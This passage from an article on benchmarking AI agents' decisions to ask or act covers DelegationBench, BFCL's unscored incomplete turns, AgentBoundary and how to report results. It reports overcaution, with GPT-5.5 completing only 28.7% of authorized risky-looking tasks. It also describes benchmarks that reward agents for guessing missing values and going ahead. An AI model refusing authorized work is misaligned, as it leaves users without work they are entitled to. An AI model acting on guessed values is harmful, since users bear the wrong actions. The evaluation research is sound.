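Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on new ones. He presents it as a counterexample rather than a baseline. The rule shows that an agent could get a high score without noticing the features that the pairs vary, but it doesn't show that the models work this way. DelegationBench tests whether they do with six sets of four scenarios, which combine risky or mild wording with serious or trivial consequences. In one set, the agent is about to "permanently delete" or "remove" either a disposable cache file or thesis_final.docx.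 Averaged over the ten models, the wording changed the act rate by 1 to 10 percentage points, depending on the set, and the consequences changed it by 1 to 94. In every set, the consequences changed the act rate at least as much as the wording did.

For a fairer test, an evaluator could write a crude rule using half the scenarios and score it on the other half, keeping each matched pair in the same half. If an agent can't beat that rule, its score is poor evidence of judgment.

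### What matched pairs can show

Pochampally defines a model's *pair responsiveness* as the share of pairs in which the model acts less often in the more serious version. It ranges from 45.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 70.8% for Qwen. Flash-Lite agrees most with the students, but its act rate doesn't change on any of the 12 pairs that vary the stakes. Across the ten models, agreement and responsiveness have a rank correlation of −.529, so models that agree more with the students tend to respond to fewer pairs.

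Pair responsiveness gives full credit when an agent acts in just one fewer of its five runs on the second version, so random variation can look like a response. An agent that tosses a coin in every run has a 37.7% chance of acting less often in the second version, so it would "respond" to about 18 of the 48 pairs, twice as many as the keyword rule. But it would also move in the wrong direction in about 18 pairs, so an evaluator can correct for chance by subtracting the wrong-direction pairs from the score. Qwen, the least consistent model, moves in the intended direction in 34 pairs and in the wrong direction in 2, so most of its score isn't noise.

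A higher score isn't always better, either. The students' share of votes for acting fell in 20 of the 48 pairs, or 41.7%, which is lower than any model's figure.

The pairs also need checking. When Pochampally reviewed the 24 pairs that vary stakes or reversibility, he found that 13 of them also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Removing those 13 changed some models' results substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 65 to 100. With so few pairs left, neither new figure is precise, but the original figures did not measure stakes alone.

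A pair is also uninformative if people would give the same answer regardless of the feature. Most students voted to act in only 10% of the low-stakes versions, so that share could not fall much when the stakes rose. In the pairs that vary whether other people will see the result, most students voted to act in every version. An evaluator can avoid this by trying out the pairs on a few people first and keeping those where a majority votes to act in the milder version, but not such a large majority that the feature couldn't change it.

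### When responding and matching conflict

The scope pairs don't have this problem, and they show that responding strongly to a feature can make an agent match people less well. When the user had not requested the action, every model's act rate fell by 78.3 to 100 points. The students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, which still left a majority for acting in most cases. So refusing to edit a calendar when the user only wanted a review will often lower a model's agreement score.

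The models' stricter policy is easy to defend. Of the 36 votes on the unrequested actions, 19 were to act and 17 were to hold back. If the agent has to treat all 12 cases alike, holding back is the better choice for any evaluator who considers a missed question more than 19/17, or about 1.12, times as bad as a needless one.

The evaluator should decide in advance what a pair is meant to test. If it tests a norm, such as "don't take actions the user didn't request," the agent should reverse its decision completely, regardless of the votes. If it tests whether the agent shares people's judgments, the agent's act rate should change by as much as the votes do, and an agent whose act rate falls by 100 points when the votes shift less has overreacted.

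### Changing the wording

Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five formats: the original menu of options, the same menu in varying orders, a shorter version, one phrased as a policy, and an open question without options. The largest change in how often a model acted ranged from 4.2 percentage points for the most stable model to 52.5 for the least stable. Four models changed by more than 22.5 points, which was the gap in the main study between the model that acted most often (65.6% of runs) and the one that acted least often (43.1%). A finding that one model is more cautious than another may therefore hold for only one prompt.

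Checking whether a model repeats its answers can't replace this test. More consistent models tended to shift less, but GPT-5.6 Terra shifted by 30 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by only 8.3, even though Terra repeated its answers slightly more often.

Pochampally compared formats on agreement, Brier score, missed questions and needless questions, and no format was best on all four for any model. Varying the order of the options is easy and improved every Brier score, but it often reduced missed questions while increasing needless ones. Open questions avoid giving the model a list of options, but someone then has to classify the answers. Pochampally used two language models for this, and they agreed on 85.3% of the answers. When he kept only the classifications from the model outside Terra's family, Terra's estimated act rate rose from 57.9% to 67.5%. The evaluator should report the range of results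 across formats, because no format is obviously correct.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

So far, the models have only been choosing from a menu what an agent should do about a proposed action. Pochampally also gave them the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. The models didn't see the proposed action, and they could ask the user a question at any time. Every model asked less often:

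| Model | Asks when judging a shown action | Asks when working with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
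| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Of the ten models, Flash-Lite asked most often when judging and second least often when working. It also had the best score against the students' votes, so an evaluator who chose it for its caution would have been misled.

The models could have asked less because they found safer ways to do the task, such as moving a file to the Trash instead of deleting it. This seems to explain little of the drop. Two reviewers examined 200 of the tool calls without knowing which model had made them, and from these estimated that 93.9% and 96.0% of calls to the proposed tool carried out the intended action. (A program that required every argument to match exactly accepted only 59%, mostly because of formatting differences, so evaluators shouldn't rely on exact matching here.)

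We don't know what caused the drop, because several things changed at once. The models had to construct the action themselves, they answered in a different format, and the prompt no longer mentioned permission. Listing "ask for permission" as an option may itself make models more likely to ask. Each model still called the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it had more often judged that the agent should act, but the judgments didn't predict which models would act most readily.

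An evaluator should also check what the agent's questions are about. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." to 227 questions from a model. The model then called the tool in 97.5% of cases where it had simply asked for permission, but in only 33.3% of cases where it had asked about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question about when to act. An evaluator who always gives the same reply will therefore make some good questions look useless.

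### Fixing the right answer by construction

An evaluator can build cases so that the right answer follows from how they were made, instead of asking people for it. The usual method is to take a request the agent can carry out and remove something the agent needs. The agent should act on the complete request and ask about the incomplete one.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used ranking of models by how well they use tools, contains such cases but doesn't score the decision. In half of its 800 multi-turn conversations, one turn lacks a value or tool that the agent needs. In one, the user wants to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. The agent should ask, according to the benchmark's own definition, but the scoring program skips that turn. A scripted user then supplies the missing item regardless of what the agent did, and never answers its questions.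 The developers had the program check these turns for eight days in 2024, then removed the check.

An October 2026 audit by Liu and Han (2026), *Asking Earns Nothing*, recovered the missing measurement. They matched each incomplete turn with the same turn in the complete conversation, which gave 223 usable pairs, and recorded whether the model tried to change anything, for example by placing an order. Looking up a price didn't count. They then averaged two rates:

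decision accuracy = ½ (share of complete turns where it acts + share of incomplete turns where it holds back)

This is balanced accuracy, and an agent that always acts or always asks scores 50%.

| Model | Official score on the incomplete conversations | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
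| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 makes the best decisions but comes sixth of seven on the official score. Its lead in decision quality is small, and it came first in only 77.8% of the random resamples that Liu and Han drew from the pairs. But it would have the lowest expected cost at any cost ratio above about 0.77, so its first place doesn't depend on treating the two errors as equally bad.

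Liu and Han then added an instruction to act without asking questions. GPT-5.4 acted more often on both complete and incomplete turns, but its decision accuracy hardly changed (up 1.1 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.8). Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points on the two kinds of incomplete conversation, and by 23.5 on the complete ones. When they told Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing, its decision accuracy improved by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four categories. Other evaluators could run the same test. If telling an agent to act without asking raises its score without improving its decisions, the score partly measures how readily the agent acts.

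BFCL may not be unusual in this. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agent benchmarks generally reward agents for going ahead. One of its examples is AgentBench, which scores database tasks only by comparing the final state of a table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked.

### Defining when a question is necessary

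Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a precise rule for when an agent with missing information should ask a question. The agent knows only part of the user's preferences, so several versions of the full preferences are possible. It should act if at least one action is acceptable under every version. It should ask if every version has acceptable actions but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If the request itself is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change.

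Suppose a user looking for an apartment hasn't said whether a short commute or a balcony matters more. If one apartment has both the shortest commute and the best balcony, the agent can choose it without asking. If one apartment has the shortest commute and another has the best balcony, the agent should ask which matters more. If no apartment fits the budget, the answer won't help.

Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks of this kind, half of which the agent could complete without intervening, and used exact algorithms to determine the right response. GPT-6 Astra chose the right response in 92.6% of the tasks. It failed on 14% of the tasks where it should have acted (303 failures) and under 1% of the others (18 failures). Most models do the opposite on DelegationBench, so a model's tendency to ask too much or too little seems to depend heavily on the kind of case.

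Wording still affects results when the answers are constructed. On another 540 pairs, Astra got both halves right 76.7% of the time, which rose to 98.3% when the instructions stated exactly what each response had to contain. The scoring program could read Astra's responses in both conditions, so the instructions changed its decisions.

Scoring whether an agent gets both halves of a pair right may add little to balanced accuracy. On the main set, Astra got both right in 85.6% of pairs, close to the 85.3% we would expect if its errors on the two halves were unrelated. Liu and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between success on the two halves of a pair in AgentAbstain. Reporting the rates for the two halves separately loses little information and shows which error the agent makes.

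### Where construction works, and where people still have to decide

Construction works best for missing facts, where it can be better than votes. If a payroll tool requires an employee number and an amount, "give Sarah a bonus" is incomplete whatever anyone thinks. DelegationBench has 12 scenarios that deliberately leave out a needed fact, and all ten models asked for it in every run. Most of the students chose to ask in eight of these scenarios and to act in three, and there was no majority in the other one. Scoring against the majority labels adds 4.3 points to every model's rate of needless questions because of those three scenarios, although the models seem to have been right to ask.

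The evaluator still has to check each case. Liu and Han reviewed 231 pairs by hand and removed eight because the missing item was available elsewhere or wasn't needed. In another 27, part of the request didn't depend on the missing item. In one turn, the user asks the agent to lock a car's doors and apply the parking brake, but the agent has no tool for locking doors. Under the official definition, the agent should ask, though few drivers would mind if it applied the brake first.

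A test can also build in the correct answer about permission by stating who has authorized what. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varied authorization separately from how risky a task looked. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low completion rates, since Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks and an "uncensored" version of the same model completed 90.2%. The uncensored version also blocked far fewer unauthorized actions.

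The hard cases are those where nobody has said whether the agent may act. "Review my calendar for conflicts" doesn't mention moving a meeting, yet about half of the students' votes on such cases were to act anyway. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a policy to specify which actions need explicit approval, rather than leaving that to the model. This gives the agent a clear rule, but someone still has to write the policy, and votes are a good way to find out what it should include.

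Taste raises a similar problem. If a user tells an agent to pick a photo for a birthday invitation, dozens might be suitable. Some people would be glad not to be asked, while others would want to choose. The request doesn't show which this user would prefer, and removing a fact from it wouldn't either.

For risky actions, construction depends on a threshold that it can't supply. Liu and colleagues say that an agent should hold back from an irreversible action when its confidence that the user wants the action is below a threshold. One of their examples is "Post my salary details to the company Slack channel." The request is clear and complete, so whether the agent should confirm it depends on the threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to post by mistake compared with asking unnecessarily.

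Li and colleagues' definition needs no threshold because it requires an action to be acceptable under every possible preference. If each student's vote represented one possible preference, an agent on DelegationBench could act in only the 44 scenarios where all three students voted to act. This is equivalent to setting an unlimited cost ratio. The requirement makes sense for a puzzle with two possible preferences, but in a large population somebody will object to almost any action.

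An evaluator can use constructed answers to score cases that involve missing facts or stated rules, and human votes to score the rest. The two sets of scores should stay separate, because an agent that is good at noticing missing facts may be poor at judging what people would let it do.

### What to report

Pochampally recommends reporting agreement, pair responsiveness, variation across formats, behavior with tools, and whether the resulting action was the intended one as separate quantities. The results support this. Across the ten models, agreement with the students has a rank correlation of only .115 with how often a model calls the proposed tool, and format sensitivity is unrelated to pair responsiveness. A single average would hide all of this. The table below combines his recommendations with the choices discussed earlier:

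| Part of the evaluation | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Human judgments | The exact question, who answered it, and every vote |
| Errors | Needless and missed questions separately, next to the constant policies and a crude rule |
| Costs | Results over a range of cost ratios, and the proportion of cases that call for a question |
| Matched pairs | The size and direction of the change for each feature, for both agents and annotators |
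| Wording | The range of results across equivalent formats, with the options in varying orders |
| Behavior | How often the agent asks when it has tools, what it asks about, and a human check of its actions |
| Constructed cases | How often it acts when it should and asks when it should |

Each score also needs an interval. Pochampally calculates his by resampling scenarios or pairs, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of cases but treats the three students as fixed. To include both sources of uncertainty, an evaluator can:

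1. Draw scenarios at random with replacement, keeping matched pairs and rewordings together.
2. Draw annotators at random with replacement, taking all of each person's votes.
3. Recalculate each agent's score, and the differences between agents, from that draw.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of scenarios. Flash-Lite's agreement with the three student annotators ranges from 57.3% to 78.8%, so the choice of students gives its average a standard error of about 6.3 points. With 156 independent scenarios, the choice of scenarios would give a standard error of at most 3.8 points. Three students are too few for a reliable interval, and resampling them underestimates their contribution to the standard error by about 18%.

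Comparisons between agents are more precise, because a strict or lenient annotator affects all their scores. Flash-Lite's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is 5.0, 4.6 and 0.9 points with the three students. The choice of students gives this lead a standard error of only about 1.3 points, a fifth of that for Flash-Lite's own score.
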